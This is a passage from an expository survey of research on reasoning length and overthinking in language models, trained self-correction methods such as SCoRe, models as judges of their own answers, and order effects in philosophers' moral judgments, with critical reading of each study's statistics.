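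Gema and colleagues designed most of these tasks to expose such failures. On ordinary arithmetic benchmarks, including one with irrelevant sentences added, accuracy stayed high however long the models reasoned. The experiments therefore show that inverse scaling exists, but not how often it would happen in normal use.

### Long chains can be a symptom of confusion

As with slow chess moves, a long chain of thought may be wrong because the question was confusing rather than because the model kept thinking. Gema and colleagues' two sets of runs help to separate these explanations. On the logic puzzles, when the models chose their own length, longer answers were less accurate for at least seven of the nine models. When the researchers controlled the length, at least three models became *more* accurate with larger budgets, and five showed no clear trend. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on the fruit questions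 with five distractions fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest, but no such fall appeared when the researchers set the length. Claude Opus 4's losses on the fruit questions appeared in both sets of runs, so they are the best evidence here that reasoning itself did the damage. (Asking for more reasoning increased the actual length only modestly, so the controlled runs may have missed some effects.)

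Comparing several answers to the same question controls for difficulty, but some answers still start worse than others by chance. *Re²* (2026) reports an experiment with 128 answers per problem, in which longer answers to the same problem were less accurate. Its explanation is that a bad start causes both the length and the error. When the researchers made a model continue from the opening of an existing chain of reasoning, it often did much worse than when it started afresh, and the gap grew with the length of the opening. Many long wrong answers may therefore have gone wrong near the beginning.

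Charts of accuracy against length can also mislead. Suppose a model is working on four problems and currently has the right answer to three. It finishes two of those three and keeps working on the remaining two problems, one of which it has right. Accuracy on the unfinished problems has dropped from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed.

Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, separated this effect from real changes in the answers:

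change in accuracy of unfinished chains = change in answers within the chains still running + change in which chains are still running.

They applied this to a small version of DeepSeek-R1 working on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, accuracy among unfinished chains fell by 4.4 percentage points. The chains that kept running gained 20.0 points, but the chains that finished, most of them correct, dropped out of the average and lowered it by 24.4. They repeated the calculation for eleven combinations of model and setting, covering six models. The chains still running improved on average in all eleven, though one of the gains was small enough to be chance.

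### Counting flips as the chain grows

*When More Thinking Hurts* controls the length of reasoning directly. The researchers cut off a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 at budgets between 500 and 16,000 tokens, and if the model tried to finish early, they added the word "Wait" to keep it going. They counted helpful and harmful flips on 60 AIME problems.

| Budget in tokens | Accuracy | Helpful flips | Harmful flips |
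|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 118 | 38 |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 87 | 52 |
| 6,000 | 50.2% | 67 | 58 |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 43 | 61 |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 24 | 79 |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 11 | 83 |

Helpful changes of answer outnumber harmful ones at small token budgets, but harmful changes overtake them at about 7,000 tokens, 60 to 55. The researchers conclude that more thinking beyond this point does harm on average.

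However, the columns contradict each other. Accuracy can rise only if helpful flips outnumber harmful ones, and it kept rising until 12,000 tokens. If each row counts every flip from that budget up to 16,000 tokens, as it is supposed to, 43 helpful and 61 harmful flips after 8,000 tokens would leave the model with 18 fewer right answers out of 60, a fall of 30 percentage points. The reported accuracy instead rose by 1.1 points. Harmful flips also couldn't increase from row to row, because each row covers less of the chain than the one before.

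So the 7,000-token figure is not safe to rely on. The accuracy column supports only the weaker conclusion that gains shrink as the budget grows and disappear by about 12,000 tokens. The final fall of 0.9 points is about half a problem out of 60. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, accuracy peaked at 55.6% with 10,000 tokens and fell to 53.1% with 16,000, a difference of about five questions.

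The researchers also checked whether the effect came from forcing the model to continue. Chains that grew long without forcing showed a similar decline, but they came mainly from hard problems, so difficulty rather than length may have caused it.

Their reading of individual chains is more useful. In 54 of 80 randomly chosen harmful flips, the model explicitly reconsidered a right answer and rejected it. In another 16, it tried a second valid method and made a mistake, and in the remaining 10, the text had become repetitive and unfocused. So models do abandon right answers, though the counts don't establish how often.

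### Forcing an answer after every step

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, measured overthinking at a much finer scale. They split each finished chain of thought into steps at the line breaks and cut it off after each step in turn. They then added a sentence beginning "Oh, I suddenly got the answer" to each partial chain, which made the model answer at once. They counted a case as harmful overthinking if any of these forced answers was right but the final answer was wrong.

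In one study, five models answered questions about images. When a model reached the right answer at some point, it still ended on a wrong one 11% of the time on multiple-choice questions and 24% of the time on free-form questions, where it had to write its own answer. Two text-only models showed the same pattern. Qwen3 was right on 55.8% of GPQA questions at the end of its reasoning, but would have scored 77.9% if it had always stopped at its first right answer. On AIME the figures were 58.3% and 91.7%.

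The researchers say that only someone with the answer key could stop there. The larger problem is that this method counts right answers reached by chance. A model that answers a four-option question at random has a 25% chance of being right each time. Over ten independent answers, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%. Qwen3's chains on GPQA averaged about 125 steps. A model that guessed throughout would almost always reach the right answer at some point, and the method would record that it had found the answer and then lost it.

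Caldarella and colleagues reply that luck should matter less on free-form questions, where a random answer is rarely right, yet those questions had the higher rate of harmful overthinking. This is a good reply to the idea that the model answers completely at random, but it is less convincing for long chains. Qwen3's chains on AIME averaged 372 steps. A blind guess there has a one in a thousand chance of being right, but 372 independent guesses would include the right answer 31% of the time.

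The measure is still flawed even though real forced answers are neither blind guesses nor independent of one another. A model may switch between two or three plausible answers, one of them right, until it stops. It then passes through the right answer without ever having good grounds to prefer it, whatever the format of the question.

*ThinkBrake* (2025) reports an experiment that forced an answer after every sentence of reasoning. Stopping at the best sentence, again chosen with the answer key, repaired 61% of the failures on AIME and similar problems. The researchers took this as evidence that overthinking, more than lack of ability, had caused the failures. But checking more often also gives each chain of reasoning more chances to be right at least once, which could equally explain the result.

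Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, reduced the role of luck by asking for 16 answers at each stopping point instead of one, across six models and 963 questions. On average, accuracy was 9.0 percentage points lower at the end of a reasoning chain than at its most accurate point.

| Questions | Accuracy with no reasoning | Accuracy with full reasoning | Loss from best point to end |
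|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science, four options) | 37.0% | 63.2% | 17.0 points |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 25.8% | 62.1% | 12.4 points |
| AIME | 13.1% | 67.2% | 4.9 points |
| MATH-500 | 69.1% | 94.6% | 1.8 points |

The largest loss was on the multiple-choice questions, whereas Caldarella and colleagues found the reverse. This weakens the free-form reply, although the two teams used different models and questions.

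Even with 16 answers per stopping point, chance can inflate the measured loss, because the researchers picked the best of many noisy measurements. Suppose a chain has a 50% chance of producing the right answer at each of 20 stopping points, so that further reasoning changes nothing. With 16 answers at each point, the best point will score about 73% on average, and the chain will appear to have lost 23 points by the end. Guan and colleagues found an average loss of 11.1 points with 4 answers per point, 9.9 with 8, and 9.0 with 16. The loss was still shrinking as they added answers, so the true loss is probably smaller than 9.0 points.

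### Restarting from a right answer

A fairer test is to choose a point in the chain regardless of how the chain ended, then generate the rest again. Zhou and colleagues did this with a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They checked its answers every 512 tokens and found 379 problems on which it had the right answer by 2,048 tokens. For each problem, they generated four separate continuations from the first check at which the answer was right.

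If continuing did no harm, all the final answers would be right. On average, accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 5.2). Some of the 379 right answers may have been lucky, in which case overthinking did even less damage.

The losses were concentrated in a few problems. From 348 of the 379 points, the model kept the right answer all four times. Twelve of the original chains had gone on to a wrong answer, and when the model restarted from the points in those chains, it kept the right answer only 47.9% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the rest. So this model is prone to abandon the right answer on particular problems, and repeated attempts would reveal them.

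In another experiment, the researchers inserted into 90 of the chains a sentence that announced an error and gave a wrong answer as the correct one. The model was right 32.2% of the time when forced to answer immediately afterwards, but 93.6% of the time when allowed to continue, close to the 94.4% it scored without the false hint. A forced answer can therefore reflect the last thing in the text rather than the answer the model would reach if it continued, which is a problem for every method that forces answers partway through.

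This is the best evidence so far on how often models lose a right answer by reasoning longer, and it suggests they rarely do. But it comes from one small model solving mathematics problems, with at most 4,096 tokens per chain. Harm may be more common in other settings. Caldarella and colleagues had another model classify 4,842 cases of harmful overthinking on image questions. Most involved misreading the picture or faulty logic, and few involved miscalculation. Nobody seems to have run the restart test on such questions.

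### Useful rechecking and repetition

Checking an answer can catch an error, but it can also just repeat the same calculation. Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that distinguish the two in 960 chains that a small Nemotron model wrote for AIME problems (*Know When to Stop*). They counted numbers that the model had worked out three or more times, and phrases that mark a contradiction, such as "which is impossible".

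Incorrect reasoning chains were longer, as usual. But among chains of similar length, the incorrect ones contained more recalculation and self-contradiction, and the gap was larger for recalculation. Length alone therefore doesn't fully distinguish good reasoning from bad.

*The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) reports that correct chains on AIME usually turned back for the first time earlier than wrong ones did, at about 2,000 words instead of 3,000 by one measure. In the last part of the chain, turning back was about five times as common in wrong chains as in correct ones. Turning back early may mean that the model has detected a bad approach early enough to replace it. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025), the best predictor of errors was the share of steps that led nowhere, which was more consistent than length or the amount of reviewing.

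Marjanović and colleagues described a behavior in DeepSeek-R1 that they called rumination. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes their account. R1 first defines the problem, then breaks it down and works towards an answer, then goes through cycles of reconsidering before it decides. In rumination, these cycles keep returning to framings of the problem that the model has already tried. This resembles human rumination in its repetition, but the finding doesn't imply low mood.

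Hu and colleagues also report that models rarely change an answer when they recheck it. This limits both the harm and the benefit of rechecking. Still, in one of the studies Hu and colleagues review, including such rechecking in the training data improved models' first attempts.

All these comparisons are correlations, and a model that is stuck will repeat itself whether or not the repetition does any damage. Lee and colleagues changed the training itself. Standard reinforcement learning penalises every part of a reasoning chain that ends in a wrong answer, including the part that found the right one. Their method, DASH, splits the chain wherever the model commits to an answer, then rewards the segments that reach a right answer and penalises those that reach a wrong one. The reward shrinks each time the model confirms the same right answer.

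The best version of DASH averaged 59.5% across four sets of mathematics problems, compared with 58.1% for the same training without it. Results varied, and accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 50.3% without DASH to 47.5% with it. DASH also increased useful self-criticism in the correct chains, which contained an average of 0.92 contradictions that the model went on to resolve, compared with 0.47 after standard training.

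Simply rewarding short correct chains worked less well. Average accuracy was 56.9%, about the same as with standard training, and accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 61.8% to 58.5%. Some of the rechecking that such a reward discourages was evidently useful. DASH can separate useful rechecking from unnecessary rechecking only because it has the answer key during training.

### Stopping rules and effort settings

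Longer reasoning still helps a lot on average. In the experiments by Guan and colleagues, the six models were right 36% of the time with no reasoning and 72% of the time with full reasoning. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, accuracy on the hardest competition problems kept improving up to about 8,000 tokens. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that length matters most on questions a model can solve some of the time, and makes little difference on the easiest questions or those the model can hardly ever solve.

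A rule that stopped each chain at the ideal moment would keep these gains and avoid the losses. Guan and colleagues calculated that a rule with access to the answer key could reach about 81%, although this figure and their measure of loss include the same lucky passes. A rule that set one limit for all attempts at a question could reach 76%. Zhou and colleagues found much less room for improvement on mathematics, where a perfect rule added 1.8 points for one model and 2.5 for another.

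Stopping rules that don't use the answer key do worse than those that do. Caldarella and colleagues tried ending the chain of reasoning once the answer had stayed the same for two steps. This cut the average chain from 17.2 steps to 5.1, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 63.2% and the rate of harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 14.1%. Waiting for five unchanged steps raised the overthinking rate further, to 18.4%. Zhou and colleagues replayed 44 versions of such rules on one model, and none improved accuracy while using fewer tokens.

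Stopping at the right time is difficult partly because a stopping rule has to compare the chance that the current answer is right with the chance that the final answer will be. Imagine two chains that each have a 50% chance of ending on the right answer. If the current answer has a 75% chance of being right in the first chain and 25% in the second, the model should stop the first and continue the second. A program that only predicts whether chains will end correctly can't tell them apart, however accurate it is. For now, stopping rules mainly save computation. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, stopping on warning signs such as frequent changes of answer kept 97% of peak accuracy with 60% of the computation.

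Using the answer key to choose training data is also risky. Cutting every chain of reasoning at its first right answer would produce shorter examples, but some of those chains would have reached the answer by chance. A model trained on them would learn to stop before it had good reason for its answer. Restarting the model several times from the same point would show which answers were stable.

Commercial models now let users choose a level of reasoning effort, and the highest isn't always the best. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at extra-high effort. At extra-high effort, it failed eight tasks it had solved at high effort and solved five it had failed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Another model, Inkling, solved 16 more questions overall at medium effort than at low, but failed all four attempts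 at five questions it had solved at low effort. Nobody seems to have published the restart test for models like these, so it's unclear how much of this is overthinking and how much is ordinary variation between attempts.

More effort also can't supply information that a model doesn't have. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested models on 85 visual problems, such as counting objects in a picture. Raising GPT-5.5 from no reasoning to extra-high effort multiplied the cost per problem almost a hundredfold, but accuracy rose only from 2.4% to 10.6%. Claude Fable 5 did no better at 31 times the cost. The models had failed to pick out the right details from the images, and more reasoning did little to correct that.

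## Teaching a model to revise its own answers

Reasoning models often reconsider an answer without prompting. With older models, developers got a similar effect by asking them to answer, review what they had written, and answer again. If this procedure made answers more accurate, the revised answers would be an easy source of training targets. Several early studies reported large gains in accuracy.

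Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some of those gains depended on the answer key. The earlier researchers had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, so the model revised only its wrong answers and could never make a right one wrong. The table compares Huang and colleagues' results with and without the key, allowing up to two rounds of revision. CommonSenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

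| Model and questions | First answer | Revised, with the key | Revised, without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the GSM8K questions. When it changed an answer, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. The fall in accuracy over the 1,319 questions implies about 16 more harmful changes than helpful ones. On the 1,221 CommonSenseQA questions, the difference was about 415. The wrong options in that test often look relevant, so a model asked to find problems with its answer can easily switch to one of them.

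With the answer key, even random guessing looks like self-correction. The first version of *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* replaced the model's revisions with random guesses among the options it had not yet tried. Each question has five options, so after a wrong first answer, two guesses among the remaining four will include the right one half the time. Guessing twice would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, almost as high as its own revisions did, and GPT-4's from 82.0% to 91.0%, well above the 85.5% it reached by revising.

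Other gains came from a poor first prompt. In one earlier experiment, models had to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but only the revision prompt made clear that they had to use them all. When Huang and colleagues put that requirement in the first prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of the concepts before any revision, compared with the 67.0% the original experiment reported after revision. Revising then lowered coverage to 75.1%. Weak first answers had made revision look useful in the original experiment, as they did when people first had to answer on instinct.

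### The wording of the request

*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) disputed the negative result. Phrases such as "find problems" hint that the first answer is wrong, and a model may change its answer because of that hint alone. In one example, a model abandoned a correct answer after such a request but kept it when the request was neutral.

But Huang and colleagues had also tried a neutral prompt, which told GPT-4 Turbo that its answer could be either correct or incorrect. After two rounds, its accuracy on CommonSenseQA went from 84.0% to 83.0%, a difference of two answers on a test of only 200 questions.

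Zhang ran a larger test in which 11 models revised the same first answers to BoolQ questions under five instructions. Average accuracy fell under all five, but least under the neutral one. Instructions that pushed harder for a switch added more changes from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

A developer could instead revise only some answers. Zhang trained small programs to select them using features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on BoolQ fell from 80.8% to 72.3% when it revised every answer, but rose to 86.0% when a program selected which ones to revise. The same approach failed for Qwen3-Coder-30B on questions about cause and effect. Revising every answer raised its accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but the program blocked the helpful revisions, so accuracy stayed at 56.1%. Zhang treats these results as exploratory.

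### Finding errors and fixing them

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* points out that self-correction relies on the assumption that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it. This is true of some problems. For example, checking a proposed solution to an equation may take one line, even if finding the solution took a page.

Language models seem to have more trouble recognising mistakes than correcting them. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, found that models generally struggled to locate logical mistakes but could fix them once someone showed them where they were. A model's failure to find a mistake is also weak evidence that the reasoning is correct. In Google Research's *Can large language models identify and correct their mistakes?*, 85% of the chains of reasoning were wrong, and treating a chain as correct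 when a model found no error in it worked little better than calling every chain wrong.

Models also find errors that aren't there. *MatSciBench* (2025) reports that when five models revised their answers to materials science questions, they made 342 answers worse and 233 better. In 69.6% of the cases where an answer got worse, the model had wrongly criticised a correct answer. Accuracy fell by 2.6% on easy questions and 1.1% on hard ones. Checking a solution in this field often takes nearly as much knowledge and care as producing one, so a model that doesn't know enough to solve a problem probably can't check the solution either.

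Some models revise well without extra training. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked its answers by writing questions about them and then answering those questions. Across three difficult question sets, it corrected 40.8% of its wrong answers and made 7.5% of its right ones wrong. At those rates, revision raises accuracy as long as accuracy before revision is below 0.408/(0.408 + 0.075), or about 84%.

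### How SCoRe trains revision

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried to teach models directly to correct their own answers. Their method, SCoRe, trains a model to attempt a problem twice. Between attempts, the model is asked to fix any error but is not told whether its first attempt was right.

The researchers first tried fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on recorded corrections. In one version, the model learned from its own successful revisions. In another, it learned from wrong answers they had paired with right ones. They also tried adding examples in which both answers were right, to teach the model not to change correct answers. The table gives results on MATH-500, with flips as a percentage of all problems.

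| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Helpful flips | Harmful flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful revisions | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus unchanged right answers | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus unchanged right answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
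| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Training a model to imitate recorded pairs of first and revised answers failed in two ways. A model trained only on successful corrections did not learn when to leave an answer alone, and examples of unchanged answers made it rarely change anything. The recorded mistakes also came from the model before training, and it made different mistakes as training changed its first answers. The model became better at correcting the recorded answers but worse at correcting its own new ones.

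Reinforcement learning solves the second problem because the model always practises on its current mistakes. It doesn't solve the first, because the model earns the same reward for correcting a wrong first attempt as for getting the first attempt right and repeating it. When Kumar and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning on the second attempt, both attempts improved but the gap between them did not grow, and the model soon stopped changing most answers.

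SCoRe has two stages to prevent this:

1. The first stage rewards only the second attempt and penalises the model for moving away from its original first attempts. The reward is roughly *r*₂ − *βD*, where *r*₂ is 1 if the second attempt is right and 0 if it is wrong, *D* measures how far the first attempts have moved, and *β* sets the size of the penalty. The first attempts stay about as flawed as before, so the model can earn more only by revising better.
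2. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus of *α*(*r*₂ − *r*₁) to the second, where *r*₁ is the reward for the first attempt and *α* is ideally greater than 1.

If *α* is 2, for example, the reward for the second attempt is 3 if it corrects a wrong answer, 1 if it keeps a right one, 0 if both attempts are wrong and −2 if it replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

This bonus could in theory encourage bad first attempts. In the example, two right answers earn a total of 2 across both attempts, while a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 3. That doesn't seem to have happened on MATH-500, where first-attempt accuracy rose from 52.6% to 60.0%. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, first-attempt accuracy fell from 53.7% to 52.4%, but accuracy after revision rose from 56.7% to 64.6%.

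Revision improved mostly because the model changed fewer right answers to wrong ones. On MATH-500, it did this to 30% of its right answers before SCoRe training and about 2% after. The share of wrong answers it corrected rose only from about 10% to 14.5%. Both training stages contributed to the improvement. Revision added 4.4 percentage points to accuracy with the full method, 2.2 without the first stage, and 2.6 without the bonus.

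Kumar and colleagues trained another model to make a single attempt, and it scored 61.8%. The fairest measure of SCoRe's benefit is therefore the 2.6 points between that score and SCoRe's 64.4%. The second attempt takes more computation, but this seems worthwhile. With 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote over independent attempts improved accuracy by 7.4 points. Making 16 attempts, revising each one and then voting improved it by 10.5 points.

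SCoRe's reward depends on an external check throughout training. Kumar and colleagues compared each mathematics attempt with the answer key and ran tests on each programming attempt. Only the finished model revises without this check. SCoRe shows that a model can learn from an external check to revise better without one, which doesn't contradict the 2023 finding about untrained models. Kumar and colleagues trained only one round of revision and warn that later rounds may work less well.

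### Reflections that mostly confirm the answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how often reasoning models change an answer after reaching it. They collected 3,427 reasoning chains from each of eight models on five sets of mathematics problems and had another model mark every line that gave a possible final answer. They treated the text between consecutive answers as a reflection.

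Over 90% of reflections kept the same answer or moved between equivalent right ones. In most cases, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflections used 17% to 48% of each model's tokens. For all eight models, final answers were more accurate on average than the first complete ones, but only by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The count leaves out mistakes a model caught before reaching a complete answer, so it probably understates the value of rechecking.

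Training on reflections had a larger effect. Kang and colleagues took successful chains from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B that reached the right answer more than six times, and made six versions of each by cutting it off after the first answer, the second, and so on. They then fine-tuned two smaller models on each version, using the same total amount of text. The models trained on the longest version scored about 4 percentage points higher than those trained on the shortest, although the longest covered only half as many problems. More accurate first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain, and later corrections for only 0.3. The researchers suggest that a chain which checks an answer several times shows the model several ways to solve the problem.

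Training on more examples of real corrections did not teach the models to correct themselves. Their chance of fixing a wrong answer on the next try stayed between 3.6% and 5.9%, whether none or all of the training chains contained a change from wrong to right. Similarly, reinforcement learning raised first-answer accuracy by 7.7 points in one model and 4.6 in another, but increased the benefit from later reflections by only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

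This is encouraging for bootstrapping, since text that a model writes after reaching an answer can still help another model get the answer right the first time. But the chains came from different models, and the researchers kept only those that ended in a correct answer. The "first" answers also came after a good deal of reasoning.

### When the model is also the judge

A developer can also have a model judge its own reasoning and use those judgments as a reward in training. Any systematic error in the judgments then affects what the model learns.

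Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, tested 16 small models as judges of whether other models' solutions were correct. Thirteen of them gave verdicts in two ways, either at once in a single word or after reasoning step by step. On mathematics, the quick verdicts were more accurate for 8 of the 13. On general questions, which tested common sense and knowledge, reasoning was better for 8 of the 13. Some of the differences were large:

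| Judge and questions | Quick verdict | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, variations on school arithmetic | 97.0% | 90.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, competition mathematics | 91.3% | 79.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, school arithmetic | 73.6% | 90.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, working out what a pronoun refers to | 71.4% | 94.6% |

The judges could see the correct answer, and the prompt for quick verdicts told them to look only at the final answer. For mathematics, they only had to compare two numbers or expressions. A judge that goes through a wrong solution line by line may find each step plausible and accept the conclusion. However, Laddha and colleagues did not isolate this cause, and the difference in prompts could explain part of the result. Working out what a pronoun refers to is harder to do in one word, so the judges had more to gain from reasoning on that task.

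Reasoning can also make a judge too harsh. When the researchers told Phi-4-mini to be strict, its accuracy after reasoning fell from 87.6% to 75.7%, because it began rejecting correct answers. The accuracy of its quick verdicts fell only from 88.2% to 86.9%. Something similar happened when researchers asked models to find problems in their own work.

A model that judges its own answer without an answer key has a harder task than these judges did. The gap in knowledge that caused an error may also make the error look right. When models estimated the same quantity thirty times, they mostly repeated their mistakes, and a model reviewing its own answer can repeat them too.

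*AudioRSI* (Fan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless reports steady gains from self-criticism. They trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to answer questions about sound recordings. For each question, the model writes eight chains of reasoning, and a copy of the model compares them in pairs while listening to the same recording. A chain scores 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and its average against the other seven becomes part of its reward. Every 200 training steps, the current model replaces the copy, unless its accuracy has fallen below the copy's.

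The critic has no more information than the model that wrote the chains, but it can check them against the recording. If a chain mentions a barking dog and the recording has none, the critic can reject the chain.

The rest of the reward depends on whether the answer is correct. A right answer earns 1, and the critic's score can add at most 1, so the critic can never make a wrong answer score higher than a right one in the same format. It mainly favours better reasoning among answers that are equally right or wrong.

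The fairest comparison is with Ke-Omni-R, which starts from the same model and uses the same training questions but has no self-criticism in its reward.

| Test | Before training | Ke-Omni-R | AudioRSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | 71.5% | 74.6% | 76.1% |
| MMAR | 56.7% | 60.9% | 64.0% |
| MMSU | 60.6% | 62.1% | 62.5% |

Self-criticism therefore seems to add between 0.4 and 3.1 percentage points, and ordinary training accounts for much of the rest. Accuracy on new kinds of questions kept rising during training when the critic was updated, but levelled off with a fixed outside judge.

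### Distilling a model's own better answers

The benefit of distilling a model's second answers depends on why they are better than its first. The large gains in the Sokoban experiment came from training on second attempts that had succeeded after feedback from the puzzle.

A second answer that adds no information can be worse than the first. Perfectly distilling the untrained Gemini model's revisions on MATH-500 would lower its first-answer accuracy from 52.6% to 41.4%, while doing the same with the SCoRe model would raise its accuracy from 60.0% to 64.4%. Kumar and colleagues actually trained Gemini on its own successful revisions for three rounds, and its first-answer accuracy rose to 55.4%, although its revisions did not improve. They used the answer key to select the revisions for training, so the model was learning from more than its own opinion.

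In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 15 rounds without an answer key. One copy of the model wrote problems, another answered them, and the most frequent answer to each problem served as the target. Accuracy on separate test problems peaked in the fourth round and began to decline in the ninth.

Wang and colleagues blame a lack of new things to learn. To measure novelty, they trained a small language model on the text from each round and checked how much harder the next round's text was for it to predict. By the third round, the new text was no harder to predict than the old. They show mathematically that training beyond that point behaves like distilling a model on answers it already gives with high confidence. The experiment is therefore relevant to self-distillation, but it doesn't test it directly because the model also wrote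 its own questions.

One suggestion is to stop training when the measure of how hard new answers are to predict stays below a tenth of its first value for two rounds in a row. This could prevent some of the decline, but the measure detects repetition rather than error. A round full of new mistakes would also be hard to predict, so a developer who relied on the measure alone could keep training on them.

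## Revising judgments about values without an answer key

In the experiments on self-correction, researchers could count how many wrong answers a model corrected and how many right answers it made wrong. Nobody can do that for a question such as whether a doctor may lie to a dying patient, because people disagree about the answer and no test settles it. A developer who trains a model on its revised moral judgments needs another way to tell whether the revisions are improvements.

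### Three standards for a better judgment

One standard for a revised judgment is whether it agrees with the person's earlier view. This can expose a temporary distortion, such as the one that led some women to choose posters they later liked less. But by this standard every change of mind is a mistake, including giving up a prejudice.

Another criterion is stability under further reflection, by which a judgment is better if the person would keep it after thinking more. Iterated amplification relies on something like this, since it treats the view a person would reach after thinking for a very long time as the one to copy.

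The third standard is agreement with other informed judges, such as the professional tasters in the jam experiment. But informed people can share a mistake. For long periods, for example, most educated people accepted slavery.

More stable judgments are easy to mistake for more correct ones. Suppose a woman considers the dying patient many times and approves of the lie 60% of the time. Any two of her answers will match 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. She then adopts the principle that kindness outweighs honesty and approves of the lie 95% of the time, so two answers now match 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time. Her judgment is equally stable whether or not the lie is right, but her accuracy rises from 60% to 95% if it is right and falls from 40% to 5% if it is wrong.

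Inconsistency is more informative. If someone's answer changes with a detail that shouldn't matter, at least one of the answers is wrong, even if nobody knows which.

### Philosophers and the order of the cases

Experiments on the trolley problem use this kind of test. A runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone intervenes. In the Switch version, you can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the Push version, you can stop it only by pushing a man into its path. Many people accept diverting the boxcar but reject pushing the man. People can justify this difference with the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming someone as a foreseen side effect.

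In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) showed such cases to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities, varying the order. The order changed judgments by similar amounts in all three groups. People who saw Push first tended to rate the two actions as equally bad, while only about half of those who saw Switch first rated them equally.

The order of the cases also seemed to affect which principles philosophers accepted. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62% of philosophers endorsed double effect after seeing Switch first, compared with 46% after seeing Push first. The experiment also included a pair of cases about moral luck, such as whether a drunk driver who kills someone is more to blame than one who gets home safely. Endorsement of double effect was 70% when the order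 of both pairs favoured treating the cases differently, and 28% when both orders favoured treating them alike. Schwitzgebel concluded that many philosophers had picked a principle to fit judgments they had already made.

A later study, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015), tested whether reflection protects people from these effects. It recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half of the participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They took a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley case, compared with 49 for the others.

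Instead of Push, some participants saw Drop, in which a lever opens a trapdoor under the man. Everyone also chose between two responses to a disaster, such as a disease that would otherwise kill 800 people. One response saves 200 people for certain. The other has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody, so both save 200 on average. Some participants read how many people would be saved, and others read how many would die.

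| Judgment | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Rated Push and Switch equally | 24% (Switch first) | 45% (Push first) |
| Rated Drop and Switch equally | 46% (Switch first) | 70% (Drop first) |
| Philosophers who chose the gamble | 32% ("saved") | 79% ("die") |
| Others who chose the gamble | 43% ("saved") | 83% ("die") |

Presenting Push and Switch in one order led to 21 percentage points more wrong answers than presenting them in the other, whether or not the two cases deserve the same rating. Reflection did not detectably reduce the effects of order or wording, and neither did a philosophy degree. Philosophers who said they were experts on these cases, or already had stable opinions about them, were no less affected, although those comparisons involved fewer people.

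Reflection did change some answers. Among people told to reflect, 39% rated the two trolley cases equally, compared with 54% of the rest. A supporter of the doctrine of double effect would count the lower share as progress, while someone who thinks only the number of deaths matters would count it as a loss.

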